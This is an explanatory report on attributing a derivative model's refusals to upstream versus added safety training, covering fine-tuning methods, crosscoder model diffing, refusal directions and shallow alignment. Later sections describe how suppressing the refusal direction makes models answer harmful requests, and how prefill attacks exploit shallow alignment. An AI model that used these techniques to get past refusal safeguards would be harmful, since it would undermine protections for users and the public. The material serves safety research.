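# What a model inherits when a lab adds safety training to another developer's instruct model

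## What does it mean to add safety training to someone else's instruct model?

A large language model generates text one fragment at a time. Models of the same design differ in their weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections between a model's processing units (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training adjusts these numbers. A developer can publish the finished weights as a file, and anyone who downloads it can continue training from where the developer stopped.

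Many models now in use were made by training another developer's model further. Microsoft made MAI-DS-R1 from DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Cursor started its coding model Composer 2 from another company's weights. When the extra training is for safety, both developers have shaped how the resulting model responds to dangerous requests. If it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the original developer's training, the second developer's, or both. The same is true if it evades a political question or has a fault that nobody intended.

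### How a developer makes an instruct model

The developer first pretrains the model by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting the weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of one). Most developers don't publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on 50 or 100 billion more to prepare the model for long documents.

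The result is a pretrained model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions. The difference between continuing text and answering is smaller than it used to be, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction examples and worked reasoning into the middle phase. Still, a developer who wants a model that converses reliably has to train it further, usually with some mixture of three methods.

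Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on written requests paired with good replies, making those replies more probable. In safety examples, the request is harmful and the reply is a refusal. The amount of SFT data is small compared with pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million SFT examples, of which 10,957 come from CoCoNot, a dataset about requests that a model should not simply comply with.

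Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the commonest version, training reduces this quantity for each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀(y) is the probability from a frozen copy made at the start, y_c is the chosen reply and y_r is the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. DPO trains the model to make the chosen reply more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the frozen copy. When a lab runs DPO directly on another developer's model, that model is the frozen copy, so DPO measures every change relative to inherited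 behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score can measure both safety and usefulness. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) scores replies to harmful requests higher the less they help, and replies to harmless requests higher the more they help, so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

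Latif and colleagues also measured safety across the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with an AI judge marking one reply per harmful request. On SORRY-Bench, a standard collection of such requests, 39.0% of the pretrained model's answers gave harmful help. The share fell to 3.0% after SFT, rose after DPO, and was 3.9% in the finished instruct model. On a second collection, AILuminate, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT, then rose to 9.8% in the finished model. Nearly all the safety improvement came from SFT, and later stages, which were mostly for other purposes, reversed some of it. A variant that skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on general tasks gave harmful help in 55.7% of its SORRY-Bench answers, more than the pretrained model. The results show that training with no safety aim can change a model's safety substantially,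 but they can't separate the effects of data and method because the variants differ in both.

### Release, and what happens next

Most developers who share a model release only its weights, not its training data and code. This is called an "open-weight" release, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The developer also decides which stages of training to publish weights from. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba has not released the pretrained version of Qwen 3 32B, so anyone who wants to build on it must start from the version that Alibaba has already trained to converse.

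A lab that starts from a released instruct model skips pretraining and most of the training that follows. It then applies the same three methods with its own data and publishes the result under its own name. This can save a lot of time and money. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of further training on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips, at a cost of roughly $2.75 million. The safety training can also require very little data. Latif and colleagues used 30 training prompts to reduce harmful output from VibeThinker-3B, which another team had made by training a Qwen model to reason.

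The terms used to describe this kind of training are inconsistent, especially "base model". Ettinger and colleagues use "base" for the pretrained model, Olmo 3 Base. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the "base_model" field records whatever a fine-tuned, compressed or merged model started from, according to the site's *Model Cards*, and that may be a model with its own full safety training. DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-R1 has a "Base Model" column that includes both Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and pretrained models such as Llama-3.1-8B. NVIDIA gives Llama3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model for the derivative that DeepSeek lists under Llama-3.1-8B. The discrepancy matters because the derivative began with Meta's refusal training already in its weights only if NVIDIA's account is correct.

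A *pretrained model* has learned only to predict text. An *instruct model* is a pretrained model its developer has trained further to follow instructions, usually with some safety training. The *upstream model* is the third-party model that a second lab starts from, normally an instruct model. *Added training* is everything the second lab does to the upstream model's weights, and the *derivative* is the resulting model.

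Reuse of this kind is routine. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They count a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and trains, merges or quantizes them (stores them at lower numerical precision so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run), but not if it only shares a design or code. Human annotators traced the ancestry of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Models derived by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% of downloads, by continued pretraining 16%, and by quantization 4%. Models derived in two or more rounds accounted for 7%. Most derivatives of instruct models should fall in that group, since an instruct model already derives from a pretrained one.

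These shares show that building on other people's weights is common, but they cover image and speech models as well as text, and they do not separate out safety training. Longpre and colleagues also found that three groups that mainly repackage models for easier use, partly by quantizing them, accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. Many users therefore run a copy that is one step further from the lab that trained it.

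### Upstream weights plus a change

Added training leaves the design of the model alone and shifts its numbers, so the derivative's weights are a sum:

$$W_{\text{derivative}} = W_{\text{upstream}} + \Delta_{\text{added}}$$

The upstream weights are the sum of the pretrained weights and the change from the upstream developer's instruction and safety training. The file that the second lab releases contains both, plus the change from its own safety training.

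The lab can train every weight, or it can restrict in advance how the weights change, usually with a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The weights are stored in large tables, or matrices, and the adapter limits the change to each one to the form *sBA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix, *A* is a short, wide one and *s* is a scaling number. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the lab trains only 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many. The original weights stay frozen during training, and afterward the lab can add *sBA* to them or ship the adapter as a separate small file. In the training runs behind *What Broke & Why* (2026), adapters moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did.

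Even unrestricted changes to a model's weights are small. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared seven pretrained models with their instruct versions and found changes of between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights. The changes are also spread widely across the model. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that instruct training left only 2 of the 339 blocks of numbers in Qwen2.5-7B unchanged, and none of the 291 in Llama-3.1-8B, but that the average change within a layer was under 5% in six of eight model families.

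The direction and location of a weight change matter far more than its size, so "5% different" does not mean "95% the same behaviour". Altaf started with the pretrained version of a small Qwen3 model, which solved 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. The real change to its weights produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%, while a random change of exactly the same size cut the score to between 4% and 6%. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), training an arbitrary selection of parameters moved the weights about as far as training a well-chosen selection, but hardly altered the model's predictions.

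Part of the reason is that effects compound, because each layer of the network works on the output of the layer before and each token the model produces becomes input for the next. Refusals are especially sensitive to this compounding. Earlier research that Latif and colleagues review found that safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, and a slight shift in probability between "Sure" and "I can't" largely determines the rest of it. Altaf measured how much each training stage changed the weights of OLMo 2, the previous generation of Olmo. SFT changed them by 9.8%, while DPO and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than half a percent. If the proportions are similar in Olmo 3, a very slight change to the weights was enough to double its rate of harmful answers on AILuminate between SFT and the finished model.

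Inspecting how training changed a model's weights reveals little about what the model learned. Altaf trained a small model with DPO, then repeated the training with the better and worse replies swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the properly trained model favoured the better reply 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is chance. Yet the two weight changes had the same size and nearly the same shape, and they overlapped about as much as the changes from two runs with correctly labelled pairs. The experiment used one small model that had learned its preferences only moderately well, but it suggests that comparing two weight files can show that training took place, and roughly how much, but not what it was for.

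Users do not always get the change a lab trains. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) covers a single model in 16-bit and 4-bit formats. In the 16-bit version, one group of components accounted for 43% of the change. In the 4-bit version, those components did not change at all, because the adjustment was too small to reach the next number the format can represent.

### Further training is not distillation

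News coverage often confuses further training with distillation, which is a different way of building on another developer's model. Further training starts with the original model's weights and adjusts them. In distillation, a lab collects the original model's outputs and trains a different model to reproduce them, so it doesn't need access to the weights. Anything the original didn't express in the collected text has no obvious way into the new model, whereas it is already present when further training starts.

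A release can build on one model's weights and train on another model's outputs. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning other developers' weights on samples generated by DeepSeek-R1. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the upstream model is Meta's instruct model, and the training samples came from R1. By the definition that Longpre and colleagues use, it derives from Llama and not from R1, even though it is named after R1 too. Any odd refusal behavior could come from either Llama or R1.

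### What the second lab does not have

A lab that downloads an instruct model usually gets the weights, a licence and a short description. It seldom gets the pretraining data, so it cannot look up which texts about a subject the model was trained on. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with openly available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

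The original safety data is normally missing too. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that most available instruct models were safety-trained with methods their developers have not made public. Its study of how well such training lasts therefore used an instruct model built for the purpose from public datasets. Labs often mix safety examples into new training to preserve old safety behaviour, but a second lab without the original examples has to guess at substitutes.

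The upstream developer's internal test results would also show the weaknesses it found and did not fix. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the public descriptions of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Three quarters had some safety-specific content, but this was often just a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested the model or where it had failed. The paper describes a "hidden heritage problem", in which people further down the chain cannot tell whether a model's refusal style comes from some earlier system.

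A few developers disclose more about their training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses only public datasets and publishes its SFT mixture, and the Allen Institute has done much the same for Olmo 3, so a lab that builds on Olmo 3 can read the examples that taught it to refuse. Qwen 3 32B was released without such examples or a pretrained version to compare it with, so a lab that builds on it has to work from the model's behaviour.

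## How can inherited behaviour be told apart from behaviour the added training put there?

Testing a derivative shows what it does, but not whose training made it do so. To tell where a refusal came from, one has to know whether the model would still refuse without the added training, and whether it would still refuse if the second lab had done the same added training on a model that had never had the upstream developer's instruct training. The refusal is clearly inherited from that instruct training only if the model would refuse in the first case but not in the second.

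A lab can often train the alternative version of a model and test it, whereas researchers in most fields have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### Four models to compare

A full comparison tests four models on the same prompts:

- The upstream model, as its developer released it. This is what the derivative would be without the added training.
- The derivative.
- The pretrained model after the same added training. This is what the derivative would be without the upstream developer's instruct training.
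- The upstream model after the same amount of unrelated, harmless training. This shows how much of the change would have followed from any further training at all.

Anyone with the weights of the instruct model from before and after the added training can compare the two. Other comparisons take extra training runs, such as giving the pretrained model the same added training, and the pretrained model is sometimes unavailable, as with Qwen 3 32B. Even when it is available, the added training may not be quite the same for both models. DPO and reinforcement learning both depend on the starting model, and a pretrained model that has never learned to converse may write poor replies for reinforcement learning to work with. Supervised fine-tuning gives the fairest comparison because the lab can train both models on identical examples.

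The harmless-training control is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning changes refusals too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models on two general question-and-answer datasets from which safety questions had been left out. The models then fulfilled substantially more harmful requests than before. To see whether the content of the data or the process of training was responsible, the researchers kept the questions, had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers, and trained the model on those. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and on one dataset it fell slightly at first. New content therefore seems to do most of the damage. (The paper describes the starting model as instruction-tuned, but links to the version that Meta releases without the "Instruct" label, so it may have been the pretrained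 one.)

This result also affects the choice of control. A lab's safety data usually contains answers that the upstream model would not have written. A control that used the model's own answers would understate the side effects of training on unfamiliar text, so harmless answers from another writer are a better match. The control should also use the same number of training steps. Fraser and colleagues point out that if two datasets differ in size, training each model for the same number of passes through its dataset gives one model more training than the other.

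### An invented example

Suppose a lab tests three of these models on 1,000 harmful prompts, and suppose the pretrained model answers every prompt. The numbers here are invented.

| Upstream model | Pretrained model with added training | Derivative | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuses | refuses | refuses | 500 |
| refuses | answers | refuses | 70 |
| answers | refuses | refuses | 200 |
| answers | answers | refuses | 80 |
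| refuses | answers | answers | 30 |
| answers | answers | answers | 120 |

Of 1,000 prompts, the upstream model refuses 600 and the derivative refuses 850. The derivative refuses 280 prompts that the upstream model did not, but no longer refuses 30 that the upstream model did. A model card would probably report only that the refusal rate rose from 60% to 85%, which would hide the 30 lost refusals. Although few, they may be important if they are concentrated in one dangerous subject.

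Both models refuse 570 of the prompts, but not all of these refusals should be called inherited, because the added training alone, applied to the pretrained model, produces 500 of them. The other 70 depend on the upstream instruct training, meaning that the derivative would have answered those prompts without it. Of the 280 new refusals, the added training alone is enough for 200. The other 80 need both kinds of training, perhaps because the upstream developer taught the model to recognise a type of request and the second lab taught it to be stricter about that type.

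Each of the 500 shared refusals has two sufficient causes, the upstream instruct training and the added training. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Removing either one leaves the refusals in place, but removing both would eliminate them. A researcher who removed only one cause at a time would therefore credit neither developer with these refusals.

The contribution credited to each kind of training depends on how the lab measures it. Removing the upstream instruct training reduces the derivative's refusals from 850 to 700, a contribution of 150. Removing the added training reduces them to 600, a contribution of 250. These add up to only 400 of the 850 refusals. If the lab instead starts from the pretrained model and adds one kind of training at a time, the contributions are 600 for the upstream training and 700 for the added training, which add up to 1,300. Averaging the two methods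 gives 375 for the upstream developer and 475 for the second lab. These add up to 850, but only because the average splits the 500 shared refusals equally, and nothing in the experiment supports an equal split.

The right number to use usually depends on the decision. A lab that wants to know what it would lose by starting from the pretrained model instead needs the 150, while a buyer judging whether the added training was worth having needs both the 280 gained and the 30 lost.

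### One recipe on several upstream models

A lab that can't get the pretrained model can apply the same added training to different upstream models. If the results differ by more than chance, the difference must come from the upstream models. A multilingual safety study discussed later used this design, but the best-known example comes from mathematics.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on maths problems. Normally only correct answers earn a reward, but the researchers also tried rewards that should have been useless, including rewards for a particular wrong answer and rewards assigned at random. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised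 it by 21.4. The Llama and OLMo models barely improved with useless rewards, and some got worse.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the Qwen model can't have learned that from them. Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing its working as Python code, though it had no way to run the code. Before the training, 65% of its answers included code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with useless rewards raised the share with code to around 90% or more. Someone who had tested only Qwen models with correct rewards would have credited the rewards with the whole improvement.

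Researchers still disagree about why this happens. In a version revised in February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute it to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model's probabilities. With random rewards, the limit restricts upward and downward changes unequally, which favours answers the model was already likely to give. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds this bias too small to explain the gains, which it also observes outside the Qwen family. It argues that stronger models improve because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident.

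In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the test questions had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a newer test, neither model could complete any problem. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, and its performance improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that useless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

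Leakage does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that random rewards improved OLMo 2's scores on newly generated problems. The study trained two versions of the model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Results varied widely, and the later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must have come from the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause of the original effect as unresolved, partly because the studies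 used different models, prompts and settings.

Mao and colleagues also report that two OLMo versions that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs after the same training with correct rewards. A lab choosing an upstream model therefore cannot assume that models with equal starting scores will respond alike to added training, and there is no obvious reason why equal refusal rates would be a better guide.

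Some of the reported gains may also come from underestimating the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers on this kind of training often compare their results with starting scores that are too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's pretrained models did much worse when prompted in the official chat format, which they had not learned. They also found that much of the apparent improvement came from the models learning that format. Similarly, if a lab runs a safety comparison and tests the pretrained or upstream model with an unsuitable prompt format, it may credit the added training with behaviour the model already had.

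None of these experiments measured refusals, so they show how a behaviour can be misattributed, but not how often this happens in safety training. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including useless rewards as a control. A lab doing safety training by reinforcement learning could easily add the control by repeating the run with random safety scores. If refusals still rise, the real scores did not cause all of the increase in the original run.

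Testing several model families shows that the upstream model matters, but not which part of its history matters, because the families differ in pretraining data, design and instruct training. Comparing a pretrained model with its own instruct version narrows the difference to instruct training. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its instruct version the same training, the instruct version gained very little. Shao and colleagues likewise found that models already trained with reinforcement learning hardly improved under almost any reward. A safety recipe could look equally weak on an upstream model that already refuses most harmful requests, even if the recipe alone would have produced many of the same refusals.

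### Comparing the models' internals

Another approach is *model diffing*, which compares the internal features of two related models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers try to break these down into features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to something recognisable, such as a request for dangerous instructions. If the derivative has a refusal feature that the upstream model lacks, the added training probably created it.

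A common tool is the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features from both models' activations. Each feature *j* gets two vectors, one for reconstructing each model's activations, and researchers compare their lengths:

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{derivative}}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{derivative}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{upstream}}\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A value near 1 suggests only the derivative does, since the feature contributes almost nothing to reconstructing the upstream model.

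This measure can produce many false positives. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the pretrained and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat version, but most were not specific to it. When a feature was weaker in the pretrained model, the crosscoder's training could shrink its vector there to zero because the standard method penalises long vectors. In other cases, the pretrained model had the same concept, but the crosscoder represented it with a different combination of features.

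Minder and colleagues largely fixed both problems by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active features. With this change, they found several features connected with refusals, including one for requests for harmful instructions and another for offensive stereotypes. They tested whether the features affected behaviour by adding them to the pretrained model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. The half of the features that the measure ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first few tokens of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half.

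The crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs, which seriously limits its use for attributing behaviour. If the added training makes an inherited refusal feature respond to more requests, the crosscoder may classify that feature as new.

One useful test, from *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), is to take a feature that seems to come from the added training and add its direction to the starting model's activations. If the behaviour then appears, the starting model already had the mechanism for it, and the training only made it easier to trigger. Narrow training can also change behaviour a great deal through small, rare changes in activations, which an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss because they hardly affect its overall accuracy. Delta-Crosscoder gives extra weight to differences between the two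 models, and it found features that controlled the trained behaviour across ten test models. Several of these started from instruct models, as commercial derivatives usually do.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extend the method to unrelated models by reserving part of the dictionary for each one. They found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. In a simulation with known answers, their version found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but usually also produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile for safety auditing, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. It is less suitable for attribution, because each false positive credits a behaviour to the wrong training. According to a 2025 update in Anthropic's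 Transformer Circuits Thread, features that belong to one model also tend to mix several meanings, so they can be hard to interpret even when they are real.

An older method from the same Transformer Circuits Thread is closer to the four-model comparison. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, researchers learn a dictionary of features from the starting model, then retrain the dictionary in stages, changing the text, the model, or both. A feature that appears only when the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data are used together probably came from the fine-tuning. The method requires the fine-tuning data, so a second lab could use it to study its own added training but could rarely use it to study the upstream developer's.

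Comparing two models' answers may often be enough to find differences between them, without examining their internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, had a language model list the differences, and grouped similar ones together. This performed about as well as a method based on features. Automated probing for refused topics, which researchers have used to study political censorship, also needs only the answers. These methods are good at discovering that two models differ, but to find out which training caused the difference, a lab still needs the right models to compare.

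### How reliable the refusal counts are

All of these comparisons depend on counting refusals accurately, which is hard because models usually generate text partly at random. The same model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. For example, Fraser and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that criticised a user for asking for a racist message, then wrote one when they ran the same prompt again.

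In the invented example, suppose the upstream model refuses each of 120 of the 1,000 prompts about half the time. If the lab ran the test twice on that same model, it would on average find 30 refusals "lost" and another 30 "gained". The 30 lost refusals in the table could therefore be due entirely to chance. Comparing the lists of refused prompts shows changes that don't appear in the totals, but it is also more affected by chance, so the lab needs to run each prompt several times.

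Randomness in training can also change a model's behaviour. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one version of Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and another fulfilled 82%. On 1,000 prompts that difference would be 90 answers, more than the 70 refusals that depend on upstream training in the example. The lab has to repeat the training to detect this variation, because testing a single derivative several times can't reveal it.

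Researchers must also decide what counts as a refusal or a harmful answer. They usually leave this to another model because there are thousands of answers to check. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested four instruct models on 1,840 harmful prompts before and after training them for ordinary tasks. One task was answering multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. After this training, the share of answers that Meta's Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful rose from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B, and from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B.

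When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent collapse in safety, they found that many were meaningless. After training on multiple-choice questions, the models often answered safety prompts with a single letter too, and Llama Guard 3 marked many of these answers as unsafe. A judge that checks only whether the answer fulfils the request might well make the opposite mistake and count a stray letter as a refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the answers' coherence as well as their safety.

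Judges also give conflicting results on coherent answers. For models trained on general instructions, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3, which detects harmful content, with the SORRY-Bench judge, which measures compliance. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, since a model can respond to a harmful request without producing harmful content. For the smallest model, harmfulness often fell during training while compliance rose. The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on a set drawn from BeaverTails.

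Using the same judge for all four models doesn't remove these errors, because added training changes how a model writes as well as what it refuses, and a judge may be more accurate on one style than another. The most useful check is probably to have people read the prompts on which the models differ. The example has 280 gained refusals and 30 lost ones, which one person could read in a day.

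## Where do a derivative's refusals of harmful requests come from?

Besides the upstream developer's instruct training and the added training, a derivative's refusals have a third possible source, pretraining. The invented example assumed that the pretrained model answered all 1,000 prompts, but real pretrained models refuse some harmful requests before any instruct training. (Refusals on political topics raise different questions and need separate evidence.)

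### Refusals from pretraining

In a 2024 experiment, three pretrained models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The chat versions of the same models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so even the pretrained models refused selectively.

The 48% is a rough figure. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This misses refusals that are worded differently and can include replies that apologise and then help. They also had to choose how to present the requests, since small changes in wording can greatly alter a pretrained model's replies. Gemma's official chat format mostly produced nonsense or repetition, so they adjusted it. The pretrained Olmo 3 that Latif and colleagues tested likewise gave harmful help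 in fewer than half of its answers, though some of the rest may have been rambling rather than refusals.

Text from other chatbots can't be the only reason that pretrained models refuse harmful requests. LLaMA 1 refused about half of them, though nearly all its training text is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT's conversations, including its refusals, then spread across the web, and models trained on recent web pages learn to predict them. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after that release, so they may have learned some refusals this way. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Chatbot text in the training data may be why newer pretrained models refuse in a chatbot's style.

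Developers may also put such text into pretraining on purpose. Alibaba pretrained Qwen 2 partly on instruction data and on text that earlier Qwen models had written, and it may have done something similar with Qwen 1.5. If so, some refusals that seem to come from pretraining come from an earlier instruct model whose text was in the pretraining data. This complicates the four-model comparison. A lab that starts from the pretrained model instead of the instruct model may still inherit some of the upstream developer's safety training.

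### How models represent refusal

A layer's activations correspond to a point in a high-dimensional space. The *refusal direction* runs from the average point for harmless requests to the average point for harmful ones. In several chat models, strengthening the activations along this direction makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and suppressing them along it makes the model answer harmful ones.

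The 2024 experiment tested whether chat training had built a new refusal mechanism or strengthened an existing one. The researchers applied the refusal direction from each chat model to its pretrained version. Strengthening this direction raised the pretrained models' refusals to more than 88% of harmful requests. Suppressing it in pretrained Gemma and Qwen removed most of the refusals they already produced. So in those two models, the mechanism existed before chat training, which mainly made it respond to more requests.

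LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Strengthening the direction produced more refusals, but suppressing it made little difference. When the researchers used a direction from the pretrained model's own activations, the model often output claims that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do the task. Chat training may have added something new in this case. The difference could be due to the age of LLaMA 1's training data, but it could also arise because LLaMA 1 is a weaker model than the other two, and three models are too few to be sure.

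Later research complicates the picture of a single direction. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, cite work that finds several refusal directions and work that separates a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. They also measured how far the direction moves when other people fine-tune a model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the directions in models built on Llama-3.2-1B ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 in their similarity to the instruct model's. For Qwen3-1.7B the range was 0.71 to 0.98. These similarities said little about how much worse a derivative had become, and some models with a nearly unchanged direction had deteriorated badly. A lab can't conclude that inherited refusals still work just because the direction behind them is intact. (Most of this evidence is in English, and whether the direction carries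 over to other languages is a separate question.)

### Why safety training mainly changes the opening words

Researchers call the concentration of safety training on a reply's first few tokens *shallow alignment*. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It compares the next-token predictions of pretrained and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B in replies to harmful requests. On a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the gap fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

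Their explanation starts from the quantity that training reduces, which adds up one term for each token of the reply:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the request, *y_t* is the token at position *t*, and *y_{<t}* is everything before it in the reply. The first token is part of the input for every later prediction, so many terms in the sum affect how the model handles it, while the last token affects only its own term. Later tokens also depend on a longer stretch of text, which dilutes the training signal. Bach and colleagues argue that training therefore changes early predictions strongly and leaves later ones only partly trained.

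Another, simpler reason is probably that even a pretrained model will usually continue a reply as a refusal once it has begun with "I can't help with that", so training has little left to correct after that opening. Ordinary safety examples also don't show a reply that begins to comply and then stops, so the model gets almost no training in recovering from a bad start.

Bach and colleagues looked for places where training had not finished by counting the tokens to which the pretrained model still gave a higher probability than the instruct model did. In harmful contexts, they found about 45 at the start of a reply and 35 further on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, none of them harmful. The count compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which is not the model it was trained from, so some of the difference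 may reflect the change of version.

A prefill attack exploits the weakness by supplying the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The attack succeeded 47.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the researchers penalised the tokens that the pretrained model favoured, the success rate fell to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks moved by less than two points. This is good evidence that the pretrained model's preferences still affected later parts of the reply. However, the penalty was much stronger than the original safety training. It pushed the difference between the two models to between 6 and 10 throughout the reply, so the test can't show which of the leftover preferences mattered.

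A second lab that uses the same training methods will presumably produce the same pattern. Its refusals and the inherited ones would then depend on the same few opening tokens, and both would build on the pretrained model's habits. Any later training that changes how replies begin could displace both kinds of refusal. Reasoning models have had this kind of training, since they begin by working through the problem.

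### When added training creates refusals

DeepSeek's R1-Distill models are a good test of added safety training because they reason well but refuse few harmful requests. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five of them on 1,000 safety examples. They began with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with a written policy for that type of harm, and R1 produced a chain of reasoning about the policy and a final answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, relevance to the policy and quality of reasoning. From the 2,368 that got full marks on all three, the researchers chose 1,000 that covered a range of topics and sources.

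Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the examples took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. Across the five models, the share of replies that Llama Guard judged safe rose by an average of 40 percentage points. The smallest model improved the most, from 35.8% to 90.3%, and the largest rose from 68.4% to 96.1%. Scores on reasoning tests fell by an average of 1.1 points, though the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 3.0 and the largest model gained 1.3.

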